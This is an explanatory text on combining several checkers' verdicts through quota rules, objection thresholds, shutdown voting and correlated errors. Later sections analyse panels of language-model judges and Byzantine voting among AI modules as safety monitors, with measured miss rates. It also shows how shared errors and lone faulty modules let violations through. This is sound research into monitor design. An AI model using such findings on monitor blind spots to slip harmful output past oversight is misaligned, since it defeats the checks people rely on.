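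Deciding constraint by constraint can still be better when several people judge the same facts and sometimes err, the case Alabert and Farré analysed. The judges in the court case disagree about one contract, so somebody is wrong on each disputed question. The town checkers don't disagree. North's privacy finding concerns North's patients, so the findings from East and South are no evidence against it. The hospital mistakenly treated "privacy in North" and "privacy in East" as one question. The hospital actually has nine constraints, and the plan breaks three of them.

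### Voting on the parts of a plan

Sometimes the members of a group vote on what a plan should contain instead of judging finished plans. Grandi and Endriss, in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, describe a committee deciding whether to pay for a university building (p1), a sports centre (p2) and more catering (p3). The existing canteens couldn't cope with both new buildings, so everyone accepts the constraint "if p1 and p2, then p3". In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

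| | Building (p1) | Sports centre (p2) | Catering (p3) | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Member 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| **Majority** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **no** |

Each member proposed a plan that complies, but the majority vote produces one that all three would forbid. *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (Endriss, 2011) gives an even simpler example. A city can afford at most two of a museum, a school and a metro. Each of three voters chooses a different pair, so each project gets two votes and the majority vote funds all three.

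Even in a much larger group, the outcome can be a combination that nobody proposed. Grandi retells an example in which 13 voters choose a Democrat or a Republican for the House of Representatives, the Senate and the governorship. They all assume that if a Republican wins the House, a Republican should also win at least one of the other offices. The Republican wins the House by 7 votes to 6, and the Democrats win the Senate and the governorship by the same margin. This combination violates the voters' shared assumption, and none of them voted for it.

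Grandi proves which constraints majority voting on the parts of a plan preserves, meaning that the outcome meets the constraint whenever every ballot does. Any constraint can be written as a set of clauses that must all hold. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a part of the plan or its negation, such as "p1" or "not p1". For an odd number of voters (three or more), majority voting preserves exactly the constraints that can be written with clauses of at most two literals each.

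Rules about pairs of parts are therefore safe. "If p1, then p2" is the clause "not p1, or p2", and "not both p1 and p2" is "not p1, or not p2". The committee's constraint is "not p1, or not p2, or p3", which has three literals and can't be reduced to shorter clauses.

If every ballot satisfies a clause of two literals, the majority outcome does too. To break the clause, the outcome would have to go against both literals, so a majority must have voted against the first and a majority against the second. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and that voter's ballot would break the clause, which is impossible if every ballot satisfies it.

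Conversely, if a constraint can't be written with such short clauses, it forbids some combination of three or more choices that becomes acceptable when any one of those choices is free to change. Three voters can each submit that combination with a different one of its first three choices reversed, and fill in the rest of the ballot so that it complies. Every choice in the forbidden combination then has at least two votes out of three, so the majority adopts the whole combination. Larger odd groups can get the same result by repeating these three ballots.

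An even number of voters can also produce ties. Suppose four voters must choose at least one of two projects and split two against two. Neither project gets more than half of the votes, so neither goes ahead, even though every voter wanted one of them.

Changing the number of votes that a part needs can protect some longer clauses. Let n be the number of voters, and let part j go into the plan if at least qⱼ of them vote for it, where qⱼ is between 1 and n. Grandi and Endriss show that such a quota rule preserves a clause of k literals exactly when

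sum of qⱼ over the negated parts + sum of (n − qⱼ + 1) over the other parts > n(k − 1).

The left side is the number of votes needed to break the clause. To break it, the outcome must include every negated part, which takes qⱼ votes for each, and leave out every other part, which takes n − qⱼ + 1 votes against each. The right side is the number of votes available for this. Each ballot has k votes on these parts, and at least one must satisfy the clause, so at most k − 1 can go against it. If the left side is larger, there aren't enough votes to break the clause.

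For the committee, the majority quota of 2 gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 on the left and 3 × 2 = 6 on the right, so the condition just fails. Changing one quota is enough to meet the condition and produce an outcome that complies. If the university building needs all three votes, the left side rises to 7, and on the ballots above only the sports centre goes ahead. If catering needs only one vote, the left side is also 7, and all three projects go ahead.

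Different constraints need opposite changes, however. The next table applies the condition to three voters and the same quota for every part.

| Constraint on three parts | Quotas that preserve it |
|---|---|
| not all three | 3 |
| if the first two, then the third | 3 |
| if the first, then the second or the third | 1 |
| at least one of the three | 1 |

A majority, with a quota of 2, preserves none of them.

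Requiring unanimity on each part (a quota of 3) preserves the first two constraints because they are Horn clauses, which have at most one literal without a "not". Suppose the constraint is "if p1 and p2, then p3", and the outcome includes p1 and p2. Every voter must have chosen both, and therefore p3 as well to comply, so the outcome also includes p3. If the constraint is "not all three", the outcome can include all three only if every ballot did, and no compliant ballot does. The same reasoning works for Horn clauses of any length and for any number of voters.

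A duty to do at least one of several things is not a Horn clause, because it has two or more literals without a "not". An example would be a hospital's duty to deliver medicines in at least one way.

| | Nurse | Van | Lockers | Delivers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| **Unanimity on each part** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **no** |

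Each voter would forbid a plan that delivers nothing, but the vote produces one. Requiring everyone's approval for each part is cautious only about including things, and it doesn't give anyone a veto over the finished plan.

Grandi and Endriss also prove that the only rules that preserve every possible constraint are those that always copy one voter's complete ballot, though not necessarily the same voter's each time. One such rule, which Endriss considers attractive, copies the ballot that differs least from the others. Copying a ballot preserves constraints that every voter respects. But if only the privacy checker knows that the courier firm keeps the patient list, copying the budget checker's ballot can still bring the firm back.

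### Intersect the permitted sets, then rank

The same fix works for all these routes. Each checker judges whole options, and the hospital removes every option that any checker forbids before comparing the rest. The permitted set is therefore the intersection of the checkers' permitted sets.

Let Pᵢ be the set of options that checker i allows, and let K be the permitted set. Setting K to the intersection of all the Pᵢ is the only rule that never admits an option some checker forbids and always admits an option no checker forbids.

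1. If K never contains an option that somebody forbids, K lies inside every Pᵢ and therefore inside their intersection.
2. If K contains every option that nobody forbids, the intersection lies inside K, so the two sets are equal.

The proof needs both conditions, because a rule that blocks everything meets the first and a rule that permits everything meets the second. The proof also assumes that each checker's objection should be enough to block an option. When five fallible engineers test the same fact, their combined verdict should therefore count as one checker in the intersection.

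After the filter, the methods that caused trouble are safe to use, because every checker allows all the remaining options. The hospital can average scores, add up rankings or take a vote. In the Borda example, only the van and the lockers remain. The budget and safety checkers prefer the van, so it wins by 2 points to 1.

The hospital should remove the forbidden options before it counts the points, rather than only striking them off the final list. Suppose two checkers rank the van immediately above the lockers, while a third ranks the lockers first, then two forbidden plans, then the van. If the forbidden plans stay in the count, the third checker gives the lockers 3 more points than the van, while the other two together give the van only 2 more than the lockers, so the lockers finish ahead. Without the forbidden plans, each checker's preference between the two is worth 1 point and the van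 wins.

When a plan has many parts, the checkers can't list every combination they allow, since 20 yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations. Instead, people can propose complete plans, and each checker can judge those. If the group has voted on the parts separately, the checkers should judge the assembled plan as a new option, because their approval of the original ballots doesn't cover it.

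## How does the number of objections required change the errors?

When checkers test different constraints, we can combine their verdicts by intersecting the sets they permit. We need another rule when five fallible engineers must reach one verdict on whether a drone is safe. If one objection is enough to reject a drone, the hospital will turn down many safe ones, but if it waits for three or four, it will accept more unsafe ones. When the engineers' errors are independent, we can calculate both error rates exactly.

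### Error rates for the five-checker panel

Each member of the five-checker panel catches 80% of violations and approves the other 20%. If blocking an option takes two objections, the panel misses a violation when no checker objects or only one does. All five approve with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The probability that a particular checker is the only one to object is 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00128, so the probability of exactly one objection from the panel is five times that, or 0.0064. The two cases add up to 0.00672, so the panel misses about 0.67% of violations.

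The same counting works for any panel. Let c be the catch rate, f the false-flag rate, v the objection threshold and C(n, j) the number of ways to pick j checkers out of n. Then

missed violations = sum over j from 0 to v − 1 of C(n, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(n − j)

false blocks = sum over j from v to n of C(n, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j).

| Objections that block | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
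| 1 (any-veto rule) | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 5 (any-approver rule) | 67% | under 0.0001% |

A single checker misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable options. A panel that requires two or three objections to block an option makes fewer errors of both kinds. The any-veto rule blocks more acceptable options than a single checker does, and requiring four objections lets more violations through than a single checker does.

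### Choosing the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how common violations are and how much each mistake costs. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, put both into one number, which they call β. Their setting is a firm that accepts or rejects projects, but in the terms used here

β = (share of violating options × cost of a missed violation) / (share of acceptable options × cost of a false block).

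The expected cost of a rule is then proportional to β × (rate of missed violations) + (rate of false blocks).

Raising the threshold from one objection to two changes the result only for options that draw exactly one objection. The five-checker panel then lets through an additional 0.64% of violations and stops blocking 20.4% of acceptable options. The any-veto rule is worth keeping only if β × 0.64% is greater than 20.4%, so β has to be above 31.8. Repeating this comparison for each further increase in the threshold gives the other boundaries. The last column converts them for a stream of options in which 1% are violations.

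| β | Best threshold | Cost of a missed violation, in false blocks, if 1% violate |
|---|---|---|
| above 31.8 | 1 | above 3,150 |
| 0.42 to 31.8 | 2 | 41 to 3,150 |
| 0.0055 to 0.42 | 3 | 0.55 to 41 |
| below 0.0055 | 4 or 5 | below 0.55 |

At the top end, if β exceeds about 2,400, even five approvals aren't reassuring enough, and it would be cheaper to block everything.

Suppose a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false block, and the hospital reviews 10,000 plans. Suppose also that 1% of plans break the constraint when the hospital's own staff write them, and 30% do when careless contractors write them. The table shows the expected number of mistakes in each case and their total harm, measured in false blocks.

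| Objections that block | 1% violate: missed / false blocks | Cost | 30% violate: missed / false blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 / 2,240 | 2,243 | 0.96 / 1,584 | **1,680** |
| 2 | 0.67 / 224 | **291** | 20 / 158 | 2,174 |
| 3 | 5.8 / 11 | 591 | 174 / 8 | 17,384 |

Requiring two objections works best for the staff's plans, and the any-veto rule works best for the contractors' plans. The best rule changes when about 24% of plans are violations. The engineers are equally accurate in both cases, so the hospital can't choose a threshold from their error rates alone.

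A general formula follows from the likelihood ratios for single verdicts. When one of this panel's approvals turns into an objection, the odds of a violation rise by a factor of 16 × 4.75 = 76. The best threshold is the smallest whole number that is at least

[n × ln((1 − f)/(1 − c)) − ln β] / ln[c(1 − f) / (f(1 − c))].

For the five-checker panel this is (7.79 − ln β)/4.33. With ten such checkers and β close to 1, the formula gives four objections. The larger panel then misses about 0.09% of violations and wrongly blocks about 0.10% of acceptable options, both lower than the five-checker panel's rates at its best threshold. Sah and Stiglitz prove, in an approximate version of their model, that a committee should require more approvals as it grows, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. For checkers like these, the best threshold approaches 36% of the panel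 as the panel grows.

They also point out that if evaluations cost nothing, a firm could easily eliminate errors by adding evaluators. That depends on the errors being independent. When checkers tend to miss the same problems, adding checkers can stop helping long before the errors reach zero.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Checkers can work one after another. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, each level looks at a project only if the level below has approved it, and the firm accepts the project only if every level approves, which is the any-veto rule. In a polyarchy, a project goes to one unit after another until one accepts it or all have rejected it, which is the any-approver rule. Their earlier article, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), compared the two forms with two units each. The 1988 article allows any number of units and adds committees, in which all members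 evaluate each project at the same time.

Any project, good or bad, is most likely to get through a polyarchy and least likely to get through a hierarchy. As the share of good projects rises, polyarchies therefore perform better relative to committees, and committees relative to hierarchies. If each of n evaluators approves with probability p, a hierarchy needs (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) evaluations on average and a polyarchy needs (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. The table applies these formulas to the five checkers, who approve 95% of acceptable options and 20% of violations.

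| | Verdicts on an acceptable option | Verdicts on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 5 | 5 |
| Hierarchy | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Polyarchy | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Sah and Stiglitz conclude that hierarchies and polyarchies gain on committees when evaluations become more expensive, but their committee always collects every verdict. A panel that blocks on two objections could instead work in sequence and stop at the second objection or the fourth approval. It would need about 4.2 verdicts for an acceptable option and 2.5 for a violation. If 1% of options are violations, that is fewer on average than the hierarchy needs, so saving verdicts is no reason to prefer the any-veto rule. Working in sequence takes longer, though, and Sah and Stiglitz note that when delay matters, committees do best in that respect and hierarchies worst.

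A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, measures how robust the best structure is to changes in size and argues that organisations which use hierarchies and polyarchies usually end up with a suboptimal system. Changing the size of the five-checker panel illustrates the problem. If 1% of options are violations and a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false block, the any-veto rule is best for one or two checkers but not for three. With 30% violations, it is best for up to five checkers, but with six it is better to require two objections. A hospital that adds a checker and still lets a single objection block an option may therefore make its decisions worse.

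These calculations assume that each checker's error rates stay the same when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz defend this assumption with a model in which each member receives a yes-or-no signal and can either follow it or vote the opposite way. Following the signal is always better if it is yes for at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones, and the two rates are not both exactly half. The five checkers meet that condition.

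But a checker could also ignore the signal and approve everything. Under the any-veto rule, a checker's objection changes the result only when the other four approve. In that case, as shown earlier, the chance of a violation is only about 0.03% when 1% of options are violations. A checker who knows this and weighs false blocks against missed violations as the hospital does would let the option through, and if all five did the same, the panel would catch nothing. With a threshold of two, an objection changes the result only when exactly one other checker objects. The chance of a violation is then about 2.4%, above the roughly 1% at which blocking is worthwhile, so the checker has good reason to object. Setting the threshold too low can therefore weaken the individual checks as well as cause false blocks.

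### Why May's theorem does not recommend a majority here

There is a famous argument that a majority should decide any choice between two alternatives. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states them, they are:

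- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters swap votes.
- Neutrality: if every vote flips, the result flips too.
- Positive responsiveness: a change of vote towards an alternative never moves the result away from it, and it breaks a tie in that alternative's favour.

Hansen (2009), in lecture slides that share May's title, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, gives a short proof that allows abstentions. By anonymity, only the numbers of approvals, objections and abstentions matter. Suppose approvals and objections are equal in number and the group nevertheless allows the option. Flipping every vote leaves the numbers unchanged, so the group must still allow the option. But neutrality requires the group to reverse its verdict when every vote is flipped,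 so the result must be a tie. If one abstainer now approves, positive responsiveness turns the tie into "allow", and further approvals keep it there. By neutrality, extra objections likewise lead to "forbid".

The any-veto rule meets every condition except neutrality. If four checkers approve and one objects, the rule blocks the option. If all five verdicts were flipped, so that one checker approved and four objected, neutrality would require the rule to allow the option, but the rule would still block it, as a safety rule should. With an odd number of checkers, every threshold other than the majority fails neutrality in the same way. Hansen uses a two-thirds rule to show that a rule can fail neutrality and still meet the other three conditions.

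Neutrality makes sense when two candidates compete for a post and neither has a prior claim to it. A safety panel treats "allow" and "forbid" differently because wrongly allowing an option and wrongly forbidding it have different consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a presumption in favour of one alternative, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, can justify breaking neutrality. May's theorem shows that a safety rule gives up neutrality, but not that giving it up is a mistake.

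Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, supports majority rule for a different reason. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, whichever answer is true. A majority of an odd-sized group is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that majority rule is the most reliable rule if both answers are also equally likely beforehand.

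The five checkers judge acceptable options more accurately than violations, so they don't meet the condition of equal accuracy. Even if half of all options were violations and both mistakes were equally bad, requiring two objections would be better than requiring three, with an average error rate of 1.5% instead of 3.0%. Sah and Stiglitz prove the general result that more than a majority should have to approve if β is above 1 and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

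### Voting in shutdown systems

Engineers face the same choice when they design a system that shuts down a chemical plant or a reactor if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Several channels, each with its own sensor, measure the pressure and vote on whether to shut the plant down. In an M-out-of-N (MooN) system, the plant shuts down when at least M of the N channels vote for it. A vote to shut down is like an objection, so M is the objection threshold. With two channels, 1oo2 is the any-veto rule and 2oo2 is the any-approver rule.

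A channel can fail dangerously by getting stuck, so that it will never vote for a shutdown. Suppose this happens at a rate of λ per year, and a test every T years finds and repairs stuck channels. At time t after a test, a channel is stuck with probability of about λt, as long as λt is small. Each arrangement fails on demand when too few working channels remain:

- 1oo1 (a single channel) fails if that channel is stuck. Averaged from one test to the next, λt gives λT/2.
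- 1oo2 fails only if both channels are stuck. The average of (λt)² is (λT)²/3.
- 2oo2 fails if either channel is stuck. The average of 2λt is λT.
- 2oo3 fails if at least two of the three are stuck. There are three possible pairs, and the average of 3(λt)² is (λT)².

A channel can also demand a shutdown for no reason. Suppose each channel does this s times a year and each fault lasts r years before someone repairs it. A 1oo2 system then has 2s spurious trips (needless shutdowns) a year, because either channel can cause one. A 2oo2 system trips only if both channels give false signals at the same time. One of them gives a false signal 2s times a year, and the probability that the other does so before the repair is about sr, so the rate is about 2s²r. In a 2oo3 system, any of three channels can fail first and either of the other two can follow, so the rate is about 6s²r.

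The examples in the table use λ = 0.02, s = 0.1, a yearly test and a repair time of one day.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Example | Spurious trips per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | 1% | s | one in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.013% | 2s | one in 5 years |
| 2oo2 | λT | 2% | 2s²r | one in 18,000 years |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 0.04% | 6s²r | one in 6,000 years |

Real plants don't achieve the longest of these intervals, because a single cause can disable several channels at once. The comparison still explains why 2oo3 is common. The 1oo2 arrangement is the safest of the four but doubles the spurious trips of a single channel, and each trip stops production and forces a restart, which can be hazardous. The 2oo2 arrangement almost eliminates spurious trips but is twice as likely as a single channel to fail when a shutdown is needed. Only 2oo3 beats a single channel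 by a wide margin on both measures. It also lets engineers remove one channel for repair while the plant runs. If they count the removed channel as a vote to shut down, the other two work as 1oo2.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose similar voting among AI modules. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four synchronised flight computers could outvote one that disagreed, with an independent fifth as a backup. In their driving example, four of a car's five modules correctly recognise an object on the road as a plastic bag. The fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on.

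The example assumes that the majority is right, which the car cannot determine. If the modules had the five-checker panel's error rates and 1% of such objects were people, the car should brake as long as hitting a person is more than 3,150 times as bad as stopping for a bag. Hitting a person probably is that much worse, unless hard braking endangers other people.

deVadoss and Artzt have a better reason for outvoting a lone objector, which is that a broken or hacked module could object to everything. Suppose up to b of n modules may vote in any way at all, and the rest are always right. The threshold must be at least b + 1, so that the faulty modules can't block a good option on their own, and at most n − b, so that the sound modules can block a bad one without help. With five modules and one of them faulty, any threshold from two to four will do. This rules out the any-veto rule, but it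 doesn't require a majority. deVadoss and Artzt use a stricter condition, at least 3b + 1 modules, which comes from systems whose members exchange messages and can tell different colleagues different things. If a trusted counter collects the votes, 2b + 1 modules are enough.

### What vote counts revealed on panels of three language models

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a two-out-of-three rule on language models in *HeteroGuard*. Five chat models answered 5,000 prompts, of which 30% were benign, 30% malicious and the rest complex or borderline. Panels of three small models then judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two judges flagged it. Chen and colleagues tried all 20 possible panels from a pool of six judges on each chat model. The table gives the median across panels, taken separately for each column.

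| Model that wrote the answers | Missed violations | False blocks | Share of flagged answers that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 56% | 3.5% | 53% |
| GLM-4-32B | 59% | 4.7% | 29% |
| phi-4 | 78% | 2.9% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% | 10.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 12.9% | 27% |

Three members of the five-checker panel would miss 10% of violations under the same rule and wrongly block 0.7% of acceptable options. These small judges were much weaker. The figure for phi-4 in the last column is also low partly because only about 1% of its answers were harmful, compared with about 8% for GLM-4-9B-Chat, so most of the flags on its answers were false alarms.

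Error rates depended on the choice of judges as well as the threshold. Under the same two-out-of-three rule, the middle half of the 20 panels had false-block rates from 5.4% to 18.6% on Qwen3-14B's answers.

Chen and colleagues treated the labels from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the truth. They had another advanced model label 100 of the answers, and the two models agreed on 99. But Qwen3-235B labelled only nine of those answers harmful, so the check gives little evidence about how well it recognises harm. The judges' miss rates may also be slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues counted any unreadable verdict as "safe".

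The number of flags was more informative than the yes-or-no result. On average across panels and chat models, the share of harmful answers rose with each additional flag, with the largest increase between one flag and two. Checkers that made errors independently would produce a similar pattern. If 5% of answers were harmful and three members of the five-checker panel judged them, the probability that an answer was harmful would be 0.05% with no flags, 3.6% with one, 74% with two and 99.5% with three.

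Chen and colleagues suggest using the number of flags to decide how to handle an answer. An answer with one flag could go into a log, one with two could go to a stronger reviewer, and one with three could trigger the strictest response. This avoids choosing a single threshold for every purpose, but an answer with one flag still reaches the user. Whether that is acceptable depends on β. Chen and colleagues tested only the majority rule, so their results don't show how many harmful answers a one-flag rule would have stopped or how many good ones it would have blocked.

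They did test a single specialised classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B. It caught only 13.2% of the harmful answers from Qwen3.5-9B but wrongly flagged just 0.6% of the rest. On those answers, a flag from Llama-Guard was therefore stronger evidence of harm (a likelihood ratio of about 22) than a majority flag from the median panel of three small judges (about 5).

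## What happens when checkers make the same mistakes?

The error rates calculated for the five-checker panel assume that the checkers err independently. Five engineers who trained together and read the same battery report probably won't. An error in the report can mislead all five, and then the other four approvals add no evidence to the first.

### When all five copy one verdict

Suppose that on 30% of options, picked at random, all five checkers give the same verdict, as if one had judged and the others had copied it. They judge the other 70% independently. Each checker still catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable options.

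Under the any-veto rule, this panel can miss a violation in two ways. With probability 0.3, all five checkers copy one verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time, so this case adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% to the miss rate. With probability 0.7, they judge independently and all five miss the violation 0.03% of the time, which adds only 0.02%. The same calculation works for every threshold.

| Objections that block | Missed violations: independent | Missed violations: copying | False blocks: independent | False blocks: copying |
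|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-veto rule) | 0.03% | 6.0% | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 0.12% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 26% | 24% | 0.003% | 1.5% |
| 5 (any-approver rule) | 67% | 53% | under 0.0001% | 1.5% |

The any-veto rule was attractive because a violation had to get past five separate checks, but when the checkers copy, it only has to get past one. Missed violations therefore rise nearly 190-fold under the any-veto rule, while they less than double under majority rule. Because false alarms overlap too, the any-veto rule makes slightly fewer false blocks, but the hospital still blocks 17.3% of acceptable plans and gets much less protection.

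Adding checkers who copy in the same way doesn't help. With twenty of them, the any-veto rule would still miss 6% of violations, and it would block 46% of acceptable options. Even if the checkers copied on just 1% of options, the five-checker panel would miss 0.23% of violations, about seven times the rate for independent checkers.

Shared mistakes are a problem for panels whose members repeat the same check. When each checker tests a different constraint, Berger's intersection-union guarantee still holds, because it doesn't require the tests to be independent.

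### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long dealt with this problem in machines with spare parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling these failures to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which dealt with nuclear plants.

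The beta factor is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from the common cause. (It is unrelated to the cost ratio β.) According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. The copying panel has the same structure. Each checker misses 20% of violations, and 6 of those 20 percentage points come from cases where all five miss together, so its beta factor is 0.3.

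The model changes the comparison of shutdown systems. In the earlier comparison, each pressure channel got stuck at a rate of 0.02 a year, and a yearly test found the fault. If a common cause accounts for 10% of these failures and disables every channel at once, it contributes 0.1 × 0.02/2 = 0.1% to the probability of failure on demand, however many channels there are.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand: independent | With a beta factor of 0.1 |
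|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 (either channel can shut the plant down) | 0.013% | 0.11% |
| 2oo3 (two of three must agree) | 0.04% | 0.13% |

With independent failures, 1oo2 was three times as safe as 2oo3. With a common cause, they are almost equally safe, because most of the remaining risk comes from that cause. The 1oo2 system still shuts down needlessly far more often. If 10% of false signals also have a common cause, it does so about once in 5 years, and the 2oo3 system about once in 100 years. So a common cause can weaken the case for letting any one channel shut the system down.

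### Programs written separately

People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Engineers hoped the programs would fail independently, as spare machine parts were supposed to.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference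 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000 if their failures were independent. Ganssle's blog on embedded software quotes the study's conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

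Knight and Leveson had suspected as much, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with the theoretical argument that independence can't be assumed.

Uneven difficulty can make the five-checker panel miss many more violations, even if no checker copies another. Suppose half of all violations are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, which is still 20% overall. If errors are independent within each group, the probability that all five checkers miss the same violation is 0.38⁵, or 0.8%, for a hard one and almost zero for an easy one. The any-veto rule then misses 0.4% of violations, 12 times as many as when all violations are equally hard.

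Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Hatton later showed that using several versions may still improve reliability even if they are not independent. The copying panel illustrates this, as it misses 6% of violations under the any-veto rule, compared with 20% for a single checker.

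When two checkers who only say yes or no both wrongly approve an option, comparing their answers can't expose the mistake, because the answers are the same. Each program, however, returned 241 values for each input, so two programs that failed could still give different answers, and a comparison would expose the failure. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. This works like a veto for each program, but it offers no protection when both wrongly show green.

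### How closely language models' errors are linked

Real errors are rarely either fully copied or fully independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model that allows everything in between. Each checker forms a hidden score for an option:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

W is the same for all checkers and represents what they share, such as a misleading description of the option. ε is different for each checker. Both come from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A checker approves if its score is below a cutoff, which Li and Hai set to match the checker's approval rate. The latent correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two checkers. It can differ between good and bad options.

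As the panel grows, the individual parts average out, but W doesn't. An infinitely large majority is wrong whenever W is bad enough to mislead more than half of the checkers. If each checker is right with probability p, above one half, this happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, and dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09. The majority is therefore wrong about 14% of the time. A single checker is wrong 20% of the time, so even unlimited voting removes less than a third of the errors.

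With the same correlation, the any-veto rule on the five-checker panel would miss 3.6% of violations and majority rule would miss 16%. The any-veto rate is lower than in the copying model but still more than 100 times the rate for independent checkers. Li and Hai prove that under unanimous approval, wrong acceptances always increase with the correlation on bad options.

Li and Hai then measured the correlations between real language models. Twenty-eight models cast 174,384 votes on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding planted arithmetic errors, reviewing programs, and recognising popular misconceptions. Each model voted on every item four times. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Li and Hai accessed the other eight through commercial interfaces.

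The latent correlation between open-weight models from different families averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages exclude models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes vary too little for a stable estimate. For yes-or-no verdicts that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, a little more than the 0.3 in the copying model.

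Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model therefore gained almost nothing over asking once.

Choosing models from different families did not clearly solve the problem either. After adjusting for the models' ability and the task, Li and Hai couldn't tell whether errors were more closely linked in pairs from the same family than in other pairs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that juries of mixed families did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so models from different families may still make the same mistakes.

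When Li and Hai increased committees from 3 to 25 models, average loss fell by 10% to 20% on three tasks but rose slightly on the arithmetic task. Loss here is the expected cost used earlier, with the same cost ratio β.

Li and Hai also compared three ways to choose the number of approvals required. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items and tested the choices on the other half, with cost ratios from 0.25 to 4.

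| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected cost, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected cost, with the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Choosing the threshold by how much harm each kind of error causes accounts for 82% of the total improvement, so a designer should first stop treating majority vote as the default. Modelling the correlations between checkers' mistakes added a smaller gain and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. But a better threshold can't supply evidence that the checkers lack. These averages also cover only moderate differences in harm between missed violations and false alarms, whereas underestimating how often checkers miss the same violation does the most damage when a miss is extremely harmful.

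### Why unanimous approval can be weak evidence

Suppose 1% of options are violations. The table shows the copying model's probability that an option is a violation after each possible vote by the five-checker panel.

| Objections | Independent | Copying on 30% of options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 24% |

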